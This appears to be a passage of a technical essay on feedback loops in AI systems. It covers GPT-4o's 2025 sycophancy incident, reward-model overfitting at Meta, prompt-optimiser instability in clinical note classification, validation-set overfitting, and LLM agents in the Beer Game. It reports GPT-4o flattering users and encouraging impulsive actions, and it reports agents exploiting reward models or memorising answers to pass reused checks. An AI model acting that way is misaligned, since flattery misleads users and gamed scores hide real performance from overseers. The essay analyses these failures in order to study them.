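OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model excessively agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

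OpenAI published two accounts within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a more complicated cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. It did not measure how much each change contributed.

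Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users.

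A larger A/B test might not have helped. These tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns, so they partly measure the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Testing more users would have made the estimate of approval more precise without showing whether the answers were good for them.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since wider use revealed within days what the tests had missed. But that evidence came only after OpenAI had released the model to its users, then about 500 million a week.

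Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' judgement more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Neither account includes a test of whether these procedural changes would have stopped the update.

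### Limiting how far each update goes

Meta tried a numerical limit on its chat characters. Nie and colleagues use a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, both to train the chat model and to compare versions. A win rate of 60% means the reward model scores the new version's replies higher 60% of the time. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% with the reward model for user conversations, but 43.7% with the one for internal conversations. In a seven-day test with real users, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9%.

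The chat model had overfitted to the reward model, so its replies scored high but real users did not find them more engaging. Meta now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. This cap resembles a lower correction strength because each update exploits less of the apparent improvement.

Engagement recovered in the next three versions, which kept to the limit. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. But the limit is based largely on one bad release. Meta also changed its training data and annotation guidelines after version 12 because the model was using too many emojis, and those changes may explain the recovery as much as the limit does. The limit guards against poor predictions of engagement, but it doesn't help if engagement is the wrong goal. Flattery that users enjoy could still do well in a week-long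 test.

Nie and colleagues also rely less on raw reactions than Cursor does. Their main reward comes from trained annotators, because user signals remain noisy even after filtering. The team ended up using only two predicted reactions, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, to help select training examples.

### Greedy retraining when everyone wants the same thing

Retraining can fail even if the reward is right. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the AI and its users have the same interests. Users adapt to the AI, but their prompts do not fully reveal what they want. The AI retrains greedily, without exploring.

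In every version of the problem, there is provably some chance that the system settles on a poor outcome. In a substantial set of cases, it can even end up worse than it began.

An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose 70% of users want a quick patch for a bug and 30% want a thorough repair. Getting the kind of fix they want is worth 1 to a user, and getting the other kind is worth 0. Users can add details that reveal which kind they want, but the effort of doing so subtracts 0.1 from that value.

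| Behaviour | Average value |
|---|---|
| Nobody adds details, and the assistant always patches | 0.7 |
| Users who want a thorough repair add details, and the assistant responds to them | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 |

In the first row, a user who adds details loses 0.1 and still gets a patch. An assistant that answered short prompts with thorough repairs would be right only 30% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, though not the best one, because neither side gains by changing alone. Retraining reinforces it because the data contain no detailed prompts for the assistant to learn from.

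The system could also start in the second row and decline. If the first few thorough repairs fail by chance, greedy retraining may switch the assistant to patches. Users then find that adding details makes no difference and stop doing it, so the assistant no longer receives the detailed prompts that could correct its mistake. The greedy bandit agent got stuck in a similar way, but here the users' reasonable adaptation helps make the better option harder to discover.

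Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identify the condition under which greedy learning succeeds in the long run when the learner knows how the options' rewards are related. Almost any algorithm also succeeds under that condition, so greedy learning is safe only on easy problems. On other problems, an assistant would sometimes have to give real users responses that look worse in order to test them.

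Mixing fixed data into each round of training is less risky for users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses models retrained on whichever of their own outputs users select. Training on these alone makes the model collapse towards a single output, while adding fixed reference data leads to one stable mixture. If the reference data dominate, the model reproduces them, and if user-selected outputs dominate, it converges on the highest-reward output. Meta also trains its chat characters partly on data from the original Llama 3.1 model, mainly to preserve general abilities. Reference data stabilise the retraining loop but cannot replace exploration. In the bug-fixing example, they would help only if they included detailed prompts followed by thorough repairs.

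## A clinical prompt optimiser that swung between extremes

Some outer loops rewrite the model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital studied such a loop in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They used Pythia, an open-source program that reads clinical notes and decides whether each patient has a given symptom. Pythia revises its own instructions after each round of mistakes. The researchers ran it on three symptoms, and for all three, the seventh version of the prompt did worse than the first.

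### Two kinds of error

A program that classifies notes can miss a patient who has the symptom or flag a patient who doesn't. Let TP be the number of patients it correctly flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number it correctly leaves unflagged. Then

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the symptom whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program does not flag. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. It excludes true negatives (TN), so a program gets no credit for the many easy cases without the symptom.

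That omission is useful when a symptom is rare. One of the three symptoms, brain fog (trouble with memory and concentration that can follow COVID-19), appeared in only 3% of the notes. The table gives invented results for 200 patients, six of whom have the symptom.

| Result | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 97% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Misses all six, with four false alarms | 95% | 0% | 98% | 0 |
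| Finds one, with one false alarm | 97% | 17% | 99% | 0.25 |
| Finds two, with one false alarm | 97.5% | 33% | 99% | 0.44 |
| Finds all six, with 36 false alarms | 82% | 100% | 81% | 0.25 |
| Flags everybody | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |

Accuracy is highest for programs that find almost no patients. F1 is more informative, but a program that finds one of the six patients and a program that finds all six both score 0.25.

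### How Pythia revises its prompt

The study used 400 notes, each from a different patient, which clinicians had labelled for the three symptoms. Pythia learned from 200 development notes, and the researchers measured each version of the prompt on 200 validation notes. The starting prompt contained only the symptom's name. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified the notes and wrote the revisions, in a loop with these steps:

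1. Pythia classifies every development note and calculates sensitivity and specificity.
2. It stops if both have reached their targets. Otherwise it works on the measure that is below target, and on sensitivity if both are.
3. It writes a critique of each error of the matching kind. For a missed patient, the critique lists signs that the classifier overlooked. For a false alarm, it lists the evidence against the symptom.
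4. It combines the critiques into a new prompt. To raise sensitivity, it adds descriptions of what to look for. To raise specificity, it adds exclusions.
5. It starts again, for at most seven iterations.

Each revision therefore responds to one kind of error, but most changes that reduce one kind increase the other. Suppose a prompt tells the program to flag any mention of forgetfulness, and this produces many false alarms. The next version tells it to flag forgetfulness only if the doctor attributed it to COVID-19 in the note, so the program misses patients whose doctors did not write that down. Nothing in the loop limits how much a rewrite changes the prompt, so the correction strength can be far too high. Delay can also cause swings, but it did not do so here, because Pythia received the results of each prompt before it wrote the next.

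### Seven iterations

The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. The last column is for a simple program that flags any note containing a medical term from a list that experts had compiled.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Iteration 1 | Iteration 7 | Best iteration | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (sixth) | 0.79 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (first) | 0.67 |
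| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (second) | 0.058 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0% and 100%. It fell to zero at iterations 3 and 6, where the program found none of the patients with brain fog but was still 95% to 97% accurate. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Cagan and colleagues describe a repeating pattern in which Pythia tightened the prompt to improve specificity, lost sensitivity, and then destabilised the prompt further by trying to recover sensitivity. Their results do not support their other conclusion, that the damage was inversely proportional to how common the symptom was. F1 fell by 64% for the rarest symptom, 17% for the middle one and 45% for the most common. In absolute terms, F1 fell most for shortness of breath, by 0.34, compared with 0.16 for brain fog. Sensitivity fell to zero only for the rarest symptom.

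Comparing the first iteration with the last also makes the result depend on when the run stopped. Shortness of breath had its best score at iteration 6, so a single revision caused the whole loss. If the limit had been six iterations, the run would have counted as a slight success.

### What six patients can tell an optimiser

The word list for brain fog flagged every note and had an F1 of 0.058, which implies that six of the 200 patients had the symptom. Each of those six therefore changes the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a patient with chest pain and 2 for one with shortness of breath. If a prompt's true sensitivity for brain fog is 50%, the standard error of an estimate from six patients is √(0.25/6), or about 20 percentage points.

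The swings were still real. A prompt that detects half of such patients would miss all six only 1.6% of the time, so a move from finding everyone to finding no one means that the prompt had changed a great deal. Having so few patients with brain fog did more harm in the development notes, which Pythia had to learn from. If those notes also included about six such patients, a revision to raise sensitivity could draw on at most six critiques, while a revision to raise specificity could draw on as many as 194. Rules based on six notes can easily fit the wording of those notes and fail on others.

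More notes would help, but the developer would need many of them. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 patients with the symptom, which at a prevalence of 3% means more than 2,100 notes. A developer could also add notes from patients known to have the symptom, since sensitivity depends only on them. F1 would then need adjusting, because it depends on how common the symptom is.

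### Steering the loop or choosing afterwards

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that checked the results after each iteration and, if they had not improved, told Pythia to try a different approach. The second was a selector that let all seven iterations finish and then picked the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes.

| Symptom | Guiding agent, development F1 | Guiding agent, validation F1 | Selector, validation F1 |
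|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Brain fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

For brain fog, the guiding agent reached the highest development score in the study but then identified no one with the symptom in the validation notes, a clear case of overfitting. The group's web summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), describes the guiding agent as making the swings larger. But according to the paper, it made them smaller on the development notes, and the harm came from fitting those notes too closely.

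Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing afterwards is safer than intervening, which may be right, but the evidence is thin. The two remedies tied on shortness of breath. The guiding agent showed no sign of overfitting there, since it did better on the validation notes than on the development notes. The difference for brain fog is based on six patients, and all the differences come from one set of notes at one institution.

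The selector also chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms. It prevented the collapse by discarding Pythia's later iterations, so stopping after iteration 1 would have given identical scores. For brain fog, the reported 331% improvement is over an experts' word list that flagged everybody, and it came from a prompt revised at most once.

The selector also failed to find the best prompt for brain fog. The second iteration's prompt scored 0.44 on the validation notes, while the selected prompt scored 0.25. As the invented results above show, finding one more patient can produce a gap of that size. The 0.44 is also biased upwards, because it is the highest of seven scores on the same six patients.

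The paper suggests that selection works because the loop generates prompts without information about how the selector will evaluate them. Yet Pythia already used F1 on the development notes during the loop. Whenever F1 fell from one iteration to the next, Pythia was supposed to return to the earlier prompt and treat the failed one as an example to avoid. This rollback should have damped the swings. It may have failed to do so because, as the paper describes the check, each prompt is compared with the one just before it, so the prompt after a very bad revision has only to beat the bad one. Development F1 was also a poor guide for brain fog, so a rollback could keep the wrong prompt.

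### The same overcorrection in another classifier

Education researchers found a similar problem in data with a much more even mix of cases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), Chen, Judicke and colleagues had coding agents revise the prompt of a model that labels conversations between students and an AI tutor. One label separates students who want to understand from those who just want the answer. The model was marking requests to "prove this" as answer-seeking, so the agent added a rule that such requests show a wish to understand. The model then labelled a student who had written "prove 2+2=4 for me" as wanting to understand. Agreement with human coders fell from 0.77 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the team removed the rule.

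In a later experiment, the agents usually noticed when agreement dropped and undid the change themselves. When one agent moved the checks for off-topic messages to the top of the prompt, agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.78, then returned to 0.85 after the agent partly reversed the change. These loops recovered, unlike Pythia's on brain fog, perhaps because 80 labelled sessions gave the agents plenty of examples of the common labels.

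But the scores that guided them were far too high. Three agents reached agreement of 0.91 to 0.93 on the 80 sessions they had been revising against. When Chen and colleagues repeated the process with a quarter of the sessions held out each time, agreement on the held-out sessions was 0.72 to 0.78, up from about 0.70 at the start. The best agent's apparent gain of 0.23 was really about 0.08. The researchers advise picking the version that does best on held-out data instead of assuming the latest is best.

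### Testing each revision before building on it

A selector chooses a version only after the run ends, so a bad revision can still affect every later one. A validation gate compares each new version with the current one at every step, using cases that were not used to write the revision, and the loop continues from the better version.

In *VACE*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) tested a gate in a Huawei system that alternates between training a model and revising its harness, the instructions and skills that guide the model through a task. The system writes each revision after studying failures on training tasks. The gate then runs the old and new harnesses with the same model on separate validation tasks, and keeps the new one only if it scores higher. Of 44 proposed revisions, 25 passed, 2 tied and 17 lowered the score, even though all 44 were aimed at known failures. Without the gate, the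 next round of training would have used the rejected revisions too.

The two benchmarks were OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents, and AutomationBench, which simulates office work.

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Validation score, start to best | Test score, start to selected version | Test score without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 53 | 30.28% to 60.37% | 32.11% to 45.26% | 40.67% |
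| AutomationBench | 58 | 53.08% to 81.42% | 50.26% to 75.19% | 68.25% |

The gated system did better on both tests, but its margin on OfficeQA was about five of 109 questions. Each test score also comes from a single trained agent, so another training run might have given a different margin.

The table also shows that a gain in the gate's validation score can be much larger than the gain on the test. On OfficeQA, the validation score rose by 30 points and the test score by only 13. Some of the 17-point gap is probably luck, since the researchers picked the version with the highest validation score out of many. The first revision to pass the gate on OfficeQA raised the score from 41.51% to 45.28%, a gain of two questions out of 53. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the gate relies on noisy scores and that repeated use of the same tasks can bias it.

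### How a validation set wears out

A gate would pass some revisions that were merely lucky even if it used new validation cases every time. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* why reusing the same cases adds another problem. Each new revision depends on how earlier ones scored, so information about the particular cases gradually enters the system. The cases are then no longer held out, even if the agent has never read them.

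Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) show an extreme form of this in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It used the same 20 questions to write revisions and to test them, and kept any that raised its score. Its average gain on those questions reached 24.44 points. On 100 test questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent was 2.15 points worse than at the start.

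For example, in one revision the agent stored a question it had failed, about an album of Lady Gaga remixes, along with the correct answer. It then got the repeated question right, and the revision was accepted. In the test, the agent retrieved this memory for a question about a South Korean group's debut album because both contained the word "album". The memory changed which articles the agent read, and it no longer read the one that supported its answer. The average test score fell from 54.55% to 48.00%, with 13 questions scoring lower and none higher.

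Using separate cases to decide whether to keep a revision reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a programming task, another revision raised the score on 40 validation problems from 60.5% to 64.5% but lowered it on 300 test problems from 75.07% to 67.00%. Of the 40 validation problems, four had improved, two had worsened and 34 had not changed. If a useless revision is equally likely to improve or worsen the result on each problem it affects, it will improve at least four out of six results 34% of the time.

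Stricter gates also use this kind of case-by-case comparison. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a gate that works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each case that only the new version gets right, and halves it for each case that only the old version gets right. The new version passes when the stake reaches 20, and a version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. With the ordinary rule and 40 reused problems, 30% to 42% of accepted changes brought no improvement on fresh problems. When no real improvement was available, the agent still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a similar gate that also penalises new errors more heavily than it rewards repairs.

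A gate that requires strong evidence also rejects real improvements. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that 45.59% of the revisions accepted by the ordinary rule were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for their statistical gate. Yet the average final gains were close, at 23.6 points for the ordinary rule and 24.8 for the gate, because the ordinary rule also accepted more of the good revisions. An even stricter gate in the same comparison accepted no revisions in any run, so it produced no gain. The main benefit of a well-chosen gate was steadier progress, with almost no large drops.

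How much an agent overfits to a reused validation set depends heavily on the set's size and on what the agent learns from it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude-based agents developed machine-learning models with thousands of validation cases. The agents overfitted very little when they received only a score, and they performed as well when told only whether each attempt was the best so far. When they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved versions scored over 10% better on that data than on held-out data. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), the gap between validation and held-out scores grew from 2.0 to 3.2 points as the feedback became more detailed.

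Sun and colleagues build on this by returning only the decision to accept or reject, and by requiring stronger evidence as the number of possible decision sequences grows. In their test, with 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation cases, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the usual rules were false improvements, compared with none under theirs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, likewise give their prompt-writing agent only the overall validation accuracy. The agent makes its final choice by weighing the whole history of the run instead of automatically taking the top scorer. On small datasets, this choice sometimes did better on the test.

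Held-out cases from the same source can still share a flaw with the cases used in the feedback loop. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes revisions that exploited how a benchmark's questions were constructed. The revisions worked equally well on the held-out questions, so the improvement looked genuine.

None of these gates would have fixed Pythia's search for brain fog without more patients. If a revision took the program from finding none of the six cases to finding all six, and changed nothing else, the stake in ZayxShawn's gate would rise to 1.5⁶, or about 11. The gate would still reject the revision for lack of evidence.

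## Ordering agents in a supply chain

Pythia received the results of each prompt before it wrote the next one, but an agent that orders stock usually has to decide again before its last order arrives. It can therefore overshoot even when every number it receives is accurate. If several agents buy from one another, each one's overshoot also distorts the demand its supplier sees. Researchers study this problem with the Beer Game, a management simulation from the 1960s.

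### The Beer Game and goods already on order

A retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a distributor, and the distributor buys from a factory. Every week, each firm ships what it can and decides how many cases to order. Orders take time to reach the supplier, and shipments typically take two more weeks to arrive. The players running the firms can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a firm owes its customer costs $1.00 a week. The team tries to minimize the four firms' total cost. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

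The delay makes it easy to order the same goods twice. Suppose a firm normally sells 4 cases a week and wants to keep 12 in stock. Each week it orders 4 cases to replace normal sales, plus any shortfall below 12, and the order arrives three weeks later. In week 1, customers buy 12 cases instead of 4. The table compares a firm that ignores goods already on order with one that reduces its shortfall by the extra cases already on order.

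| Week | Customers buy | Stock, ignoring goods on order | New order | Stock, counting goods on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

The firm that ignores goods on order sees the same shortfall of 8 cases three weeks in a row and orders the missing cases each time. By week 6 it has 16 cases too many. It then orders nothing until week 11, its stock falls to 4 cases by week 13, and it starts to over-order again. The firm that counts goods on order orders the missing cases once and is back on target in week 4.

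A firm's supply line is the goods it has ordered but not yet received. A firm that counts its supply line can correct the whole shortfall at once without overshooting. The simple delayed loop had to correct more gently because it did not track the corrections already under way.

### The bullwhip effect in human teams

The careless firm also misleads its supplier. Customers bought 8 extra cases in a single week, but the supplier received three large orders and then none for six weeks. If the supplier makes the same mistake, its own orders will swing even more. This growth in swings from the retailer to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. A common measure is the variance over time of the orders a firm places, divided by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the firm amplifies the swings.

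*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), which became a 1989 article in *Management Science*, analysed 11 games with 44 players in total, from undergraduates to senior executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand rose only from 4 to 8 cases, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32, and the variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders.

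Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that players counted only 34% of their supply line on average. One factory manager ignored the supply line and ordered 65% of the shortfall every week. This player's orders reached 50 cases, and the factory ended up with 69 in stock. Another factory manager counted the whole supply line and placed orders that varied less than the ones coming in. Most players blamed the customers afterwards. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew a curve that rose and fell, although demand had changed only once.

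### LLM agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM agent run each of the four firms, with the same model in all four roles. They compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, whose teams averaged $3,207 in costs over 20 weeks. The table gives the agents' average costs in dollars for the same game.

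| Model | No help | Customer demand shared | Spending cap | Both | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 | 1,236 |

The best setup cost 80% less than the average student team. Long and colleagues attribute this result to Qwen-3 4B, but their detailed results list it under Qwen2.5 3B. They also call the effect of rewording the goal negligible for advanced models, although it raised Qwen's cost by 70% and GPT-5 mini's by 22%.

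The student average is a weak benchmark because a few teams did very badly. Costs ranged from $695.50 to $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735, excluding one team that spent $208,920. Qwen's best setup beat every team, but its costs were only 6% lower than the best team's. GPT-5 mini without help had costs 33% below the student average, yet seven of the 11 student teams did better.

### Different results from identical games

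Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times with the same prompts and customer demand. The last column gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

An ordinary bullwhip ratio is based on how one firm's orders vary from week to week within a single game. To measure differences between games, Long and colleagues calculate σ²(k, t), the variance across all runs of the order that firm k places in week t. They define agent bullwhip as growth in this variance, either from one firm to the next upstream in the same week or from week to week within one firm. They found both kinds of growth with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the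 distributor's and factory's differed widely, and more so later in the game.

In real use, demand also varies, so Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance caused by different demand + average variance when demand is the same

Decision bullwhip is the upstream growth of the variation in orders that remains when demand is the same across runs. To isolate it, an experiment held customer demand at 4 cases every week. The agents' orders still diverged between runs, mostly upstream and late in the game.

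*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found the same kind of instability in a similar game. In two GPT-6 Luna runs with identical demand, the variance of the most upstream firm's orders was 8 and 134 times that of customer demand. The pilot covered only three small models and three demand sequences. Failed model calls could also overstate the instability, because the software recorded each one as an order of zero, adding a swing that no agent had chosen. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls failed. The two GPT-6 Luna runs had no failed calls.

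### Why voting did not help

Long and colleagues tried to reduce random variation in a model's answers by sampling 10 or 100 answers for every order and using the most common one. The runs still differed substantially and still included extreme orders, and using the median gave similar results. This suggests that random variation is not the only problem.

They conclude that the model's ordering policy is at fault because it overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods on order. Voting only selects the model's most frequent answer, which may also be an overreaction. But a consistently bad policy would produce the same bad game every time, so some randomness must survive the vote. They use a mathematical model to explain how a little randomness can do so much harm.

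In this model, each firm forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received, and aims to have enough stock, including goods on order, to cover θ weeks of the forecast. Each firm's target also contains a random error with variance σ². Variance that a firm receives from its customer then grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

and the variance of firm k's orders, for a given demand, is at least

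2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1))

The 2 appears because a firm that orders too much one week orders too little the next, so each error disturbs two orders. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The minimum variance is 2σ² for the retailer and about 56σ² for the factory, which is the fourth firm. If voting removed 90% of the random error, the factory's minimum would be 5.6σ², still almost three times the retailer's original minimum. The model allows negative orders and assumes independent errors, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't predict the size of the swings in a real game.

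### Stronger models and spending caps

Changing the model had the largest effect on average cost. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the cost by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with the newer Llama 4 Maverick cut it by 82%. But changing the model did not make the agents more predictable. Among the models in the 20-week game, relative variation between runs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. In dollars, the spread was about $920 for GPT-4o mini and $960 for Llama 4 Maverick.

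This remedy requires only access to a better model, but a firm usually can't choose its partners' models. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested what happens when only one firm upgrades. They started with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1 in all four roles, then gave one firm DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. When that firm was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its cost fell but the chain's total cost rose. The total may have risen partly because each agent had to minimise its own cost. Upgrading all four firms lowered the total.

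A spending cap can lower costs without retraining the model. In the 20-week game, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues limited total spending to twice total customer demand. Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, while its variation between runs dropped from 26% to 12%. The cap may help more in longer games because the swings have more time to grow, but the two results are hard to compare because the listed Qwen models differ.

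The experimenters could base the cap on total demand because they had written the demand themselves. A real firm would have to guess it. Long and colleagues warn that a tight cap can stop an agent from responding to a real rise in demand, but they did not measure the cost. Suppose, for example, that a firm that normally sells 4 cases a week may order at most 8, and demand rises to 12 a week for ten weeks. Leaving aside its initial stock and delivery times, the firm falls 4 cases further behind each week until it owes 40. After demand returns to normal, it needs another ten weeks to catch up. At $1 per case per week, the backlog costs $400. The supplier receives orders for 8 cases a week for all 20 weeks, so it cannot tell that demand tripled and then fell.

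### What to share with the agents

Agents upstream of the retailer have to infer customer demand from orders that may already be distorted. Long and colleagues added a central program that told every agent what customers had bought that week. Average costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen and 38% for GPT-4o mini.

More information did not always help. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69% for GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current demand figure alone. Data on stock and goods on order brought little benefit and often worsened the bullwhip effect.

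Other experiments with stock data had different results. When Jiang and colleagues gave agents the stock and backlogs of the other firms, the average variance of orders fell in all four of their uniform teams, from 31.4 to 13.7 for GPT-5 and from 39.4 to 20.2 for DeepSeek-V3. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), information about partners cut one bullwhip measure from 13.78 to 4.45 for Qwen-2.5. The measure fell almost to zero for GPT-4o, but only because the agent began copying its partners' orders, so the drop is weak evidence that it ordered well.

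Differences in the task may explain the conflict. Jiang and colleagues told agents how customer demand was distributed, so the agents mainly lacked knowledge of their partners. In the standard Beer Game, demand doubles without notice, and the current sales figure shows this directly. A firm should therefore test each kind of data with its own agents before sharing it. Sharing also requires the partners' consent, and it mainly reduces the swings caused by demand, while the random differences between an agent's own decisions remain.

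### Training on complete games

Long and colleagues also retrained Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning. The model played all four roles in groups of simulated games. Training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than the same role's decisions in the same week of the other games. Customer demand was random in training but followed the standard pattern in the final test. The table compares the results over 25 weeks with those of the cap. The costs with a cap were calculated from the reported percentages.

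| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Training lowered costs much more than the cap did, but the cap made the runs just as consistent. Adding a cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

The method requires computing power, access to the model's weights, and cost data from every firm. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the agents did worse than with no training. This supports pooling the firms' experience, because in the successful method all four roles trained one shared model. Long and colleagues take it as evidence for rewards based on the cost of the whole system, but their best results also came from rewarding each agent based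 on its own later cost, which had worked better than a shared reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents need a system-wide reward.

### Imperfect typhoon warnings

A forecast could help an agent act before a delay hurts it, if the agent responds in proportion to the risk. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests this with daily orders in a supply chain where an importer receives its goods through a port. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update changes the chance to 70% or 30%. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. The stated probabilities are accurate, so the port stays open half of the time.

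An order takes four days to arrive, so only orders from days 11 and 12 can arrive before the closure. The expected shortage under the first warning is 6 units, half of the 12 that the importer would miss. In simulations with a fixed ordering rule, the best response was to add about half of the expected shortage to the importer's stock and nothing elsewhere. This saved only about 1% of the chain's cost. When all four firms added the full amount, the warning raised costs.

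The LLM agents ran the chain on ten demand sequences, with and without the warnings. The table shows how much more they ordered than a fixed rule that covers the importer's expected shortage, on days 11 to 15, before an update to 70% took full effect.

| Agents | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders (fixed rule = 1) | Change in average cost from the warnings | Share of goods on order counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
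| Fixed rule | 593 | 1 | −2 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.89 | +17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.84 | +26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.34 | +62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.36 | +169 | at most 27% |

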